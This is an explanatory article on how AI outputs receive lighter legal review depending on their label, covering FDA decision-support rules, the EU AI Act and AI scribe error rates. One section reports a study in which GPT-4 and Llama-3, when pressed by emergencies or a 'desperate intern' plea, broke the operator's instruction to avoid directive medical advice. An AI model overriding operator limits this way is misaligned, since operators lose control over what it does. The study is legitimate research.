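# How AI outputs avoid scrutiny by entering through lower-review channels

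## Why the same AI output can get heavy or light review

No single law governs what an organisation may do with an AI system's output. Medical device law, privacy law, professional liability and the rules on automated decisions each cover some uses, and each attaches its duties to a category, such as a device, a file, a recommendation or a decision. An output's category depends on what the system computes, where the output goes next, and what the maker and the user call it. So the same judgment about the same person may come from a system tested before sale and be open to appeal, or it may take effect with almost no checking. Scholars have studied such choices between categories for decades in tax, customs and finance, but the literature on AI is young, and much of the law dates from 2025 or 2026.

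### One number in four places

In a hypothetical case, a model predicts that a patient leaving hospital will need 14 days of nursing care. Patients have sued American insurers over similar predictions.

The hospital's discharge planner sees the number, 14 days, on a screen. At this point it is a tool output, meaning something software shows a user, and the review tends to be a check of the product, if the law requires one. The planner's software then writes "14 days" into the patient's chart. The number is now a record, meaning an output in a file that later readers treat as information about a person or event. Records are mostly subject to rules about who may see an entry and how to correct it. Next, a reviewer at the patient's insurer receives the number as a recommendation to pay for 14 days. It is now advice, because a person formally takes the action, and the review is that person's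 own judgment. On day 15 the insurer stops paying. This is a decision, meaning an act that settles what happens to someone and that they can legally contest. Decisions tend to bring the heaviest duties, such as giving notice and reasons and allowing an appeal.

The model ran once, and its accuracy was the same at every step. If the patient appeals on day 15, they are challenging the insurer's decision, but any error in the model's output came two weeks earlier, from software that may never have needed a regulator's approval.

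A channel is the route an AI output takes to the person or file that uses it, together with the review that route requires. Pathway arbitrage means sending an AI judgment through the channel with the least review without changing its effect on people.

### When a choice of channel is arbitrage

The term "pathway arbitrage" is new and modelled on "regulatory arbitrage". Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, collects definitions of the older term. In the best known, from the tax scholar Victor Fleischer, a party exploits a gap between the economic substance of a deal and the way regulators treat it. Pollman also distinguishes jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between countries' laws, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits differences between legal categories that cover much the same activity. Pathway arbitrage is mostly categorical. Pollman's examples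 of regulatory arbitrage include Pandora, an internet radio company that bought a broadcast station to count as a mixed business and pay lower music royalties.

An AI output can avoid scrutiny by entering through a lower-review channel only if three conditions hold. The effect on the person must be the same in either channel, the duties must differ between the channels, and the party that bears the duties must control the label or the design.

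American medical software shows how a maker can gain that control. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a clinician's decisions generally falls outside medical device regulation if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Staying outside saves a developer a good deal of time and money. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that the Duke University team that built Sepsis Watch, an alert system for a life-threatening reaction to infection, worked closely with regulatory officials to make sure it qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. The paper adds that the statutory test is what the designer intends, so a human has to be part of the intended use, but the system need not depend on one to work.

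AI providers in Europe have similar control. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, mainly lets providers classify the risk level of their own systems, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act requires outside assessment only in limited circumstances.

The condition about equal effect is much harder to establish. It remains open for Sepsis Watch, since Crootof and colleagues describe how the team secured the label but do not compare what happens to patients under each label. In the invented case, someone would have to compare what happens when the insurer's computer stops payment by itself with what happens when a reviewer reads the number first. If the reviewer approves the number almost every time, and would not have arrived at it alone, the two channels have the same effect and only the duties differ. If the reviewer often sends patients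 home later than the model predicted, the channels have different effects and the lighter label may be fair.

An AI output can end up with light review without anyone planning the whole process. The software company can call its product a planning aid, and the insurer can describe the number it produces as advice. By choosing its own label, each company avoids duties it would otherwise have had.

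### Evasion, honest tiering and drift

Evasion breaks the law. An insurer that reported a doctor's review of every case when no doctor had looked would be evading, whatever it called the output. Pathway arbitrage stays within the letter of the rules, though a court may take years to decide what the rules allow. The Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty* says the US government alleged that from 2009 to 2013 Ford shipped cargo vans from Turkey with sham rear seats, declared them as passenger vehicles at a duty of 2.5% instead of 25%, and removed the seats straight after customs. Ford won at first in the Court of International Trade. The appeals court then called the seats a mere "artifice" and not legitimate tariff engineering, according to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay 365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024). Ford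 settled without a finding of liability, and the settlement included more than $181 million in penalties.

Honest risk-tiering also gives some outputs light review because their stakes are lower. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says jurisdictions now share the principle that duties should be proportional to potential harm, and the EU AI Act's four tiers are built on it. If the discharge planner uses the 14-day number only to decide which nursing homes to phone first, a light check is sensible. This becomes a problem when an insurer starts basing payments on the number while it keeps the label it had for the planner's use.

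Two laws with different aims may reasonably classify the same thing differently. In *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, Cauble (2017) discusses financial instruments that count as debt for tax and as equity under the capital rules for financial firms, and concludes that such inconsistency is not necessarily a problem. American law, for instance, excludes electronic health records from the definition of a medical device, within limits, as *Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices* explains. A hospital that relies on this exclusion when it keeps predictions in its charts is not gaming the rules.

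Firms sometimes have to guess whether a use of AI belongs in a lighter risk category, and they may guess wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* cites an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% did not conclusively fit any risk category. The study dates from March 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force, so the figure better reflects how hard the draft was to apply than how hard the final text is. But the final text is still unclear in places, such as whether an AI agent that trains a company's own staff belongs to an "educational or vocational training institution" and is therefore high-risk.

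Drift occurs when a tool's use grows without anyone choosing the growth. The chart system forwards everything in the chart, the insurer's staff find the 14-day number handy, and after a year they are using it to set payment dates. No one picked a channel, so the condition about control is not met. Once a manager at the insurer knows how the number is being used and keeps the old label anyway, the drift has become a choice and the condition is met. Similarly, datasets with a research-only licence sometimes end up in commercial products, in some cases because large organisations lose track of where data came from. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, suggest that a firm could take advantage of this by moving work into its research arm, where the EU AI Act does not apply, knowing that some of it will probably leak out. They call this willful blindness, a term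 that also describes the manager's conduct.

### A reviewer who makes the decisions better

Suppose the insurer used to let its computer stop payments, and then hires nurses to review each case first. The computer's output now legally counts as advice rather than a decision, so some duties no longer apply. The insurer controls the design and made the change only to save on compliance. But the nurses are good at the work. They catch patients whose wounds have not healed, and fewer people lose care too early.

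Under the definition above, this is not pathway arbitrage, because the effect on patients has changed for the better. The insurer's motive does not count. This may look too generous to the insurer, because a patient whose case the nurses get wrong has lost the notice or the appeal that came with an automated decision. That loss is real, and lawmakers may want to prevent it, but it belongs with the difference in duties. If it also counted as a difference in effect, every change of label would change the effect by definition, and the first condition could not distinguish between cases.

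You can't tell from the design of a process whether a firm has this kind of reviewer. In the causal terms of *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a human is a gate if the output needs their sign-off to take effect, however routine that sign-off is. A process diagram would therefore show a nurse who reads the file and a clerk who clicks "approve" 200 times a day in the same way.

Evidence about outcomes can separate them. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Adding people lowered performance where the AI was better than they were, but the combination gained where it was not. The insurer's nurses are therefore most likely to help if they were better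 than the model at judging who can go home. If they were worse, their review may leave patients worse off and the insurer with fewer duties. "The same effect" has to include that outcome, so the condition is best read as "no better for the person".

*Perverse Innovation* (Burk, 2015) describes how European seed companies responded to strict rules on genetically modified crops by exposing seeds to radiation or mutagenic chemicals. This alters the genes at random, escapes nearly all the regulation and may carry more risk than the regulated method. Patent law lets competitors design around a patent but penalises them for swapping in a known equivalent. Burk proposes that regulators similarly tolerate workarounds that bring something new and penalise trivial substitutions, rather than try to close every loophole. By that standard, a clerk who clicks is a trivial substitution for the machine acting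 alone, while the nurses are something new if the insurer can show the results.

### Avoision and the EU AI Act

Yew and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to predict such moves under the EU AI Act. They organise it around avoision, conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and so falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The word dates back at least to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Tax avoision* (1979), though Pollman credits it to the legal philosopher Leo Katz, writing in 1996.

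Yew and colleagues include a tactic in their taxonomy only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against its intent and saves the firm money. The Act's intent is hard to determine because, by their account, the law aims both to promote innovation and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a tactic can serve one aim while hurting the other. Pathway arbitrage depends instead on the effect on the person, which is also hard to measure but doesn't require anyone to infer what a legislature intended. The financial motive is easier to see. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for a system and add as much as 17% to development costs. Fines for breaking the Act run to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm facing both figures has reason to shrink its duties while staying technically legal.

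The taxonomy has three tiers, based on how much of the law the firm escapes. Tactics aimed at the Act's *scope* let the firm escape all of it. The irradiated seeds are the precedent for these tactics, and the "human veneer" is the main AI example. Under the Act, an AI system must be "machine-based" and have some degree of autonomy, so a firm could have a person make decisions on the model's advice and argue that the combined system is partly human and cannot act alone. This might barely reduce the risk, since people tend to over-rely on AI advice. And if the system were outside the Act's scope, the Act would not require the person's oversight to be effective. The legal argument looks weak, however, because the Act's definition lists "recommendations" as well as decisions among an AI system's outputs, and a model that only advises still produces recommendations. In a variant of this tactic,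 the model advises a person outside the EU, that person decides, and the firm argues that only a human decision reached Europe.

The next tier covers *exemptions*, chiefly those for research and open-source software. The last covers *categories*, where a firm accepts that the Act applies but aims for a lighter class within it. A company could avoid the high-risk duties for educational systems by presenting a product for schools as a general-purpose model with uses in education. Or it could state a narrow intended purpose, which is the use a maker gives for its product in instructions, contracts and marketing. A customer who then changes that purpose may take over the provider's obligations. A vendor of the 14-day model would therefore have an incentive to label it "for discharge planning only" and not to ask what insurers do with the number.

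The historical precedent for this tier is a 2001 Chrysler vehicle. According to Yew and colleagues, Chrysler set the distance between the wheels so that the vehicle would count as a light truck under American environmental rules, imported it as a passenger car to avoid a tax on trucks, and then removed the rear seats. This account seems to merge two cases. Mayne (2006), in *CAFE Changes Stir Debate*, attributes the truck status of Chrysler's PT Cruiser to its minivan-like seating and flat load floor. The later rule that closed the loophole introduced wheel measurements. The detail about removing seats after customs matches what happened with Ford's vans.

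Chrysler's conduct is still a clear example of choosing a category. American fuel-economy rules required each maker's light trucks to meet a separate average, which was 21.6 miles per gallon when Mayne wrote. The PT Cruiser used less fuel than most trucks, so counting it as one raised Chrysler's truck average without any change to the other trucks. Regulators responded by rewriting the rule, while Ford, whose seats a court had called a sham, paid penalties.

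Whether AI firms are doing anything comparable is mostly unknown. Yew and colleagues present the tactics they describe as hypotheses, supported by precedents from other fields and a few current observations. They state that there is so far little documentation of firms practising avoision under the EU AI Act. When they wrote, no court had interpreted the Act, and it was not yet in full effect, which they expected by 2027. The limited documentation is therefore weak evidence of what firms will do once all the Act's obligations apply.

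## Tool output: medical software that supports a clinician

The discharge planner sees the 14-day number on a screen before anyone files it or bases a payment on it. American law requires a regulator to check the software behind that screen mainly when it is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and software can be one if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition. In January 2026, the FDA loosened its approach to the most disputed exclusion, which covers software that supports clinicians.

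### What device status costs a maker

*Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices* describes the three risk classes that American law uses for medical devices. Class I devices face general controls, such as the ban on misbranding. Class II devices face some additional controls, and Class III devices, which carry a high risk of injury, need the FDA's approval before sale. Many Class II products go through a lighter review called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

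A device maker's duties continue after the first sale. It generally has to run a quality system, meaning documented procedures for design, testing, complaints and corrections. It also has to tell the FDA, usually within 30 days, when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. These duties don't apply to a company whose software is not a device, so if a hospital complains to it about a dangerous prediction, the device rules don't require it to report the complaint to the FDA.

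Evans and Pasquale (2022) point out in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* that device status also has legal effects apart from the burden and delay of the FDA's rules. They discuss lawsuits over faulty software, so a maker choosing a category may consider lawsuits as well as regulation.

### Five kinds of software outside the definition

The Cures Act added the exclusions to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as section 520(o)(1). FDA Law Blog's *FDA Updates the Regulatory Definitions of Certain Software Types* (2021) lists them: administrative software, software for a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, certain software that moves or displays data from devices, and certain decision support software.

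The administrative exclusion is broad. According to FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (2017), it covers billing, appointments, admissions, the "determination of health benefit eligibility" and the analysis of past claims to predict how much care people will use. A model that predicts 14 days of nursing care from old claims comes close to that last description, and its vendor could plausibly call it administrative if a hospital uses it to plan beds. If the vendor markets the same model as a guide to how much care a patient needs, it looks more like decision support and faces a stricter test. However, the exclusion covers support for "a health care facility", which may not include an insurer.

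The law does not treat software as a device if it stores, transfers or displays the equivalent of a paper chart and meets certain conditions. According to the FDA, health professionals or people working under them must have created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records. The software must also be part of certified health technology, and its maker must not intend it to interpret or analyse the records. A chart system can therefore store the 14-day number without becoming a device, but the function that calculates the number needs a different exclusion.

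The FDA applies these rules to each function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device software. The health secretary can also cancel a function's exclusion, after notice and a comment period, if the secretary finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Four criteria for decision support

Decision support software counts as a medical device unless it meets all four of the criteria for exclusion. The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the agency's current interpretation of these criteria but does not bind companies. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consulting firm Innolitics, reproduces the document's text and examples.

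The software must not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or "patterns" from equipment that measures the body. A pattern means repeated measurements. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is ordinary medical information, while the stream from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA accepts that there is a continuum between the two, but its examples of patterns include as few as five consecutive heartbeat intervals from a portable monitor. They also include hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen, even when the software takes them from the patient's chart.

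The software may use medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries and clinical guidelines. This includes a radiologist's written report on a scan, or a summary of what a separate, legally marketed program found in it, but not the scan itself. Findings from an image can therefore reach decision support software once a person or a regulated device has put them into words.

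The software must also support a health professional, which for the FDA includes nurses, pharmacists and clinical social workers as well as physicians. It may inform or influence their judgement but not replace or direct it. For example, it may give a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat, but not a specific diagnosis or a treatment order, except where an exception that the FDA created in 2026 applies. Any software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers fails this criterion.

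Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently rather than rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA recommends that the maker state the intended use and the inputs, describe in plain language how it developed the algorithm, and report what data it used and how well the algorithm performed in validation. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data about the patient.

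One of the FDA's examples shows how much disclosure this can require. A program reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the clinician has the time and training to assess the evidence. The FDA still considers the program a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, how the cases were distributed across sites and patient groups, or which variables drove the recommendation.

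### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The new guidance replaced a version from September 2022 that had drawn complaints from industry and Congress. Senator Bill Cassidy said in April 2024 that the old version departed unacceptably from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. The FDA published the new guidance on 6 January without first asking for public comment. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

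The largest change concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the FDA wanted a list of options, and the law firm Covington explains that developers seemed to need one for every scenario, even where only one option made clinical sense. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to use "enforcement discretion", meaning it will not enforce the device rules. It also deleted a sentence under which any risk score for a specific disease failed the test, and it now lists several risk scores as examples of software it will leave alone.

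Law firms disagree about what this means. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* tells clients that software with a single recommendation can now count as non-device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, argue that such software still fails the criterion and that the FDA has chosen not to regulate it. The text favours their reading, because the FDA still says that a specific output or directive fails. The result for developers is the same for now, but the FDA could start regulating the software without any change in the law. Covington points out that the FDA has also not defined "clinically appropriate".

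Urgent uses remain regulated. In 2022 the FDA excluded them from the exemption under the criterion about supporting a professional, and critics objected that the statute mentions no such limit. The agency has since moved the limit to the criterion about independent review, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. It has not said how soon a decision must be made to count as time-critical, but the boundary is somewhere between two of its examples. Software that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours is a device, while software that estimates the risk of death or complications 90 days and a year after a lung transplant can escape enforcement.

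The FDA's list of devices also includes software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and alerts a professional, so a system like Sepsis Watch, which the Duke team took care to qualify as decision support, would probably count as a device.

The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January with a minor revision, replacing the 6 January version. According to the revision history in the Innolitics transcript, the FDA deleted a reference to time-critical decisions on pages 13 and 14 to match the earlier update. Gonzalez and Newberger had noticed on 8 January that one such reference remained in the discussion of support for professionals, which no longer contains it. The rule on time-critical decisions remains under the independent-review criterion, and urgent software still fails both criteria in several examples at the end of the document.

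The FDA also considers automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It now treats the degree of automation and the urgency of the decision as reasons to doubt that a professional can review a recommendation independently. Cooley objects that the only support the FDA cites is a 2004 article from an aerospace institute, and that physicians make urgent decisions all the time. The complaint about the citation is fair, but the FDA's poor documentation doesn't show that the bias is absent from medicine.

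Disclosure also became somewhat easier. The FDA now asks for a summary of the software's general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user, and warns against overloading clinicians with information. Gonzalez and Newberger describe the 2022 demands as virtually impossible to meet and welcome the change for companies with proprietary algorithms. They also question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses that have not been properly validated can harm patients.

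### One risk estimate in four products

Suppose a model estimates that a 58-year-old man has a 12% chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Assume the estimate is equally accurate in every product below, to isolate the effect of the law. The classifications follow the 2026 guidance, which has a very similar example based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

| How the product makes and shows the 12% | Status | What decides |
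|---|---|---|
| From a continuous heart-monitor signal, for a doctor | Device | It analyses a signal |
| From chart data, for a doctor, with the reasons shown | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | The 2026 policy on single answers |
| From chart data, for a doctor, without the reasons | Device | The doctor cannot review the basis |
| From chart data, for the patient, with the reasons shown | Device | The user is not a professional |

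Before 2026, the version with reasons would also have been a device, because it gives a risk score. If the maker replaced the percentage with a ranked list of follow-up options, the product could meet all four criteria and would not be a device at all. The FDA would regulate the product again if the maker kept the percentage but used it to predict events in the next 24 hours, or if the maker added genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation.

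Some of these differences reflect differences in risk. Software that reads a raw signal can misread it in ways that a clinician looking at the result would not notice, and a patient is less able than a doctor to spot a bad estimate. The example leaves out the risk of misreading because it assumes equal accuracy. The difference between showing and hiding the software's reasons is harder to justify by risk, since showing them lowers the risk only if the doctor reads them and sometimes disagrees.

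### The wellness exit

A company that wants to show health numbers to the public can also avoid review through the FDA's policy on low-risk wellness products. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA revised this policy on the same day as the decision support guidance, replacing a version from 2019.

The FDA had earlier sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a wearable that estimates blood pressure. The agency argued that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature could not be a wellness product even if WHOOP tied it to wellness. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, the revised policy largely reverses that position. A non-invasive sensor may now estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose as a wellness product if the maker intends it solely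 for wellness. The maker must not claim to diagnose anything or prompt specific medical action, and it may show values that resemble clinical ones only if it has validated them.

The same blood pressure estimate from the same sensor can be a wellness feature or a medical device, depending largely on what its maker claims. A user who reads 150 over 95 on their wrist may react the same way in either case. The wellness product is allowed to suggest seeing a professional but not to call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who will get the suggestion without the reason for it.

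### Whether the clinician reduces the risk

Crootof and colleagues treat the decision support exclusion as regulatory arbitrage, because a human does checking that regulators would otherwise do. Developers who keep a clinician in the process save on review and may also avoid liability. If a physician accepts an algorithm's wrong diagnosis, courts are more likely to hold the physician liable than the developer, although the law is still uncertain. They stress that developers have this incentive even if the human is an ineffective check. They contrast this with IDx-DR, which is one of the few systems that diagnose without a human and is covered by malpractice insurance for that reason.

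If the doctor automatically accepts every estimate, the product's legal class changes without changing its risk. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and the software together as one system, rather than always adding people or always removing them. Their examples of laws that already do this successfully include those for medical devices, railroads and nuclear reactors, so a maker that leaves the device category also leaves a regime they consider a model.

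Defenders of the exclusion have two conflicting replies. The Federation of American Hospitals (FAH, 2020) told the FDA that if a human makes the decision, software only ever gives a recommendation, however strong. It argued that the FDA cannot draw "artificial distinctions" between software that drives a decision and software that merely informs it. This is the reasoning Crootof and colleagues warn about, because it rests on the clinician's presence and would apply equally to a clinician who approves everything.

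The other reply relies on the criterion about independent review, which a clinician's presence alone does not satisfy. The mammography program had a trained user with time to think, but the FDA still classed it as a device because the user lacked the information to disagree. Urgent software fails the criterion for a similar reason. A doctor who can see that a risk estimate left out a recent blood test, or that the developers validated it on much younger patients, has a real chance of catching an error that premarket review would have missed, since no regulator sees the individual patient.

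This reply is better, but it only partly supports the exclusion, because the criterion makes review possible without requiring anyone to do it. A maker can write excellent labelling that no clinician reads. The FDA suggests that developers may sometimes need to test usability, but a company that concludes its software is not a device generally doesn't have to submit that conclusion to anyone. Experiments on how people treat AI advice are needed to find out whether clinicians use the information they get. Until a maker has such evidence for its own product, the claim that the lighter category is just as safe is an assumption.

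### Language models that give device-like advice

The four criteria fit a product with a fixed purpose, but a general-purpose language model will answer almost any question, so it may give one user a summary of a guideline and the next a diagnosis. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep such a model within the non-device category.

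The researchers gave 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 scenarios from cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. They first told the model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation, and that it had to support a professional's judgement without directing it and avoid specific directives, especially in urgent cases. They then asked for advice on preventive care, and next on an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. Finally, they sent a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran each scenario five times, giving 25 responses per model to each kind of request, and repeated the whole procedure with 48 examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance added to the prompt.

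Every final answer about preventive care met the non-device criteria, although Llama-3 sometimes began a device-like answer and then replaced it with a refusal. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama-3's gave device-like support, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment. Including the 48 examples in the prompt did not change those overall rates. After the intern's plea, 80% of GPT-4's responses were device-like with the short prompt and 68% with the examples. Llama-3's rates were 36% with the short prompt and 76% with the examples.

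The samples are small and the models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems clinicians use now. The same model under the same instructions moved from one legal category to the other when the question changed, which is the result that matters for classification. The 2026 guidance would probably not change this, because the FDA's new tolerance for single answers does not extend to emergencies. Weissman and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the models on a task their makers did not intend, and that other prompting methods might work better.

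The study measured the legal character of the advice, not its potential harm. Telling a bystander to give naloxone for an opioid overdose is device-like, but it is also the right advice, so a model that refused to give it would be less helpful even though it complied better. Weissman and colleagues report that all the suggestions were clinically appropriate, but this is hard to reconcile with their own list of selected responses, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis, acute stroke and opioid overdose.

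Makers of general-purpose models stay outside device regulation mostly by disclaiming medical use. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which works with users' own health records, and stated that it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that this disclaimer is not decisive. The FDA can also infer intended use from a product's design, how it is distributed and what the maker knows about how customers use it. On this view, a chatbot without safeguards against diagnostic questions is a device because leaving them out is a design choice. The paper assumes that people will use the product for diagnosis, and the FDA was still leaving such chatbots unregulated when the paper was published in May. If the agency accepted the argument, makers would have much less control over whether their products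 count as devices.

Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, make a similar case about language models that behave like therapists, citing documented harms that include suicides. Warnings in the chats have become rare. EMARKETER describes a study in which 26% of AI answers to medical questions carried a disclaimer in 2022 and about 1% did in 2025. The study did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. A company can still disclaim medical use in its marketing, but a user who reads only the answers will seldom see that disclaimer.

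Clinicians have difficulty independently reviewing the basis for a language model's answer. *From "assistant" to "autonomous" (2026)* argues that this basis is a series of probabilities over words, which no clinician can usefully inspect. When the model explains its answer, the explanation is just more output. Citations can help, but the model may invent them or attach a real paper to a claim that the paper does not support. The argument about probabilities would be decisive if "basis" meant the model's internal process, but the FDA allows a maker to describe machine learning in general terms and asks for sources that the clinician can understand. A model that linked each recommendation to the right passage of a guideline might qualify, if clinicians had time to open the links.

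The FDA has not said whether it would. Its decision support guidance gives no example of a clinician's chatbot and, according to Covington, never directly addresses AI. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the paper's approach would score risk partly by how independently a function acts, from providing information without directing action to acting fully autonomously. That scale would treat the step from advice to action as a matter of degree, whereas the current test only separates devices from non-devices. The paper does not change policy and leaves open whether current law would permit this approach.

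RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it drew more than 500 comments. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has separately proposed that Congress create a framework to regulate models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, without treating them as commercial devices (RAPS, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*). Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that draft guidance on generative AI is among the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. For now, developers of clinical chatbots have to apply the four criteria themselves.

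## Records: AI judgments that later readers take as fact

Suppose a planner's software predicts a 14-day stay and writes "14 days" into the patient's chart, a type of record that American medical device law mostly does not regulate. A nurse at the next facility, a billing clerk and the insurer's reviewer may all read the entry there. Because it appears in the same typeface as measurements such as the patient's temperature, they could mistake the prediction for a fact.

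A model's estimate comes to be treated as fact in four steps. The model infers something about a person, and software saves the inference in a file. The entry then loses any sign of its source or uncertainty. If the model's full output was "14 days, probably between 9 and 22", the file may have room only for "14 days", with no mention of a model. Finally, someone who knows nothing about the model reads the entry and acts on it.

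This can happen even when everyone is honest and careful. The form has only one box for length of stay because its designer expected a person to fill it in. Copying can also make the number look better supported than it is. If the nursing home imports it from the hospital's chart, the insurer's reviewer finds the same number in two files and may think that two people agree.

Rules on correcting records offer limited help. Under federal health privacy rules, patients can ask a hospital to amend their records, but the hospital may refuse if the entry is accurate and complete. A hospital could therefore refuse to change "Predicted stay: 14 days" for a patient who turns out to need 30, because the entry accurately records what the model predicted.

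### Recording and inferring

A patient's record can contain both records of events, such as temperature readings, transcripts and lists of dispensed drugs, and conclusions, such as a predicted length of stay or the word "uncooperative" in a chart. Anyone with the audio can check a transcript against it, but to check a conclusion a reader needs the evidence and some idea of the method, and two competent people may still disagree.

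Summaries are harder to classify as records or judgments. Suppose a patient sees a doctor about a painful knee and mentions in passing that they have lost weight and feel tired. An AI-written note describes the knee correctly and leaves out the rest. Every sentence matches the audio, so the note would pass a line-by-line accuracy check. But the omission amounts to a judgment that the weight loss did not matter. A doctor who reads the note next month cannot question that judgment, because the note does not show that anything was left out.

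*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, makes the same distinction. Transcription involves fidelity to what people said, while deciding what is relevant and what the note can safely omit takes judgment. By that distinction, an AI summary is always partly inference, even if every sentence is faithful to what was said.

Doctors leave things out too, and a note that included everything would be useless. But a doctor who omits the weight loss has heard about it and chosen to leave it out. When the software omits it, the doctor makes that choice only if they notice it is missing.

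### Clinical notes

Many clinics now use ambient AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. The clinician should read and correct the draft before signing it, and remains responsible for whatever they sign. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a cardiology clinic, describes a draft that contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their cancer history. The software had turned something the patient reported into a cardiologist's advice, and the clinic's staff caught the error.

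It is easier to find out how often drafts contain errors than how often signed notes do. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis in 2024, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and real details that the software had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They judged that 5.3% of these drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One such draft falsely stated that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a discussion of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

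Among the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied figures, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Physicians may still have read the untouched notes carefully, since 68% of the rated drafts had no reported problems. The differences between physicians are more worrying. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. Ear, nose and throat doctors edited much more than family doctors, so specialty explains some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

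The pilot does not show how many errors survived into the signed notes, which is what matters to later readers. The physicians were volunteers who rated drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours later. If the software dropped a detail that the physician had also forgotten, the omission would not be counted.

Error rates depend heavily on the counting method. *One note in three* (2026) used AI models to audit 565 notes that three commercial scribes had drafted from the same 142 consultations. Changing only the reviewing instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the audit confirmed from 9.3% to 79%. Under the same strict instruction, one family of models flagged 27.8% of the sampled notes and another flagged 54.8%. The audit found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the Davis figure, but this agreement offers limited reassurance because the results vary so much with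 the audit method. A hospital that asks a vendor for an error rate learns little unless it also asks how the vendor measured it.

It is also unclear how much a physician's edits improve a note. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes physicians who reviewed drafts by g-AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients, and by human clinicians. Across both kinds of draft, the physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances. Yet independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans after the edits. The usual measures of note quality may not suit AI-written text, as the paper acknowledges, so the ratings could have missed some gains.

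A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language has little chance of catching an interpreter's error before signing an AI scribe's note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. Ten of the errors were in relaying the patient's own words, and one scribe carried over eight of these and the other all ten. These are small numbers from a simulation, but when such an error does reach the note, a later reader will take the interpreter's version for the patient's.

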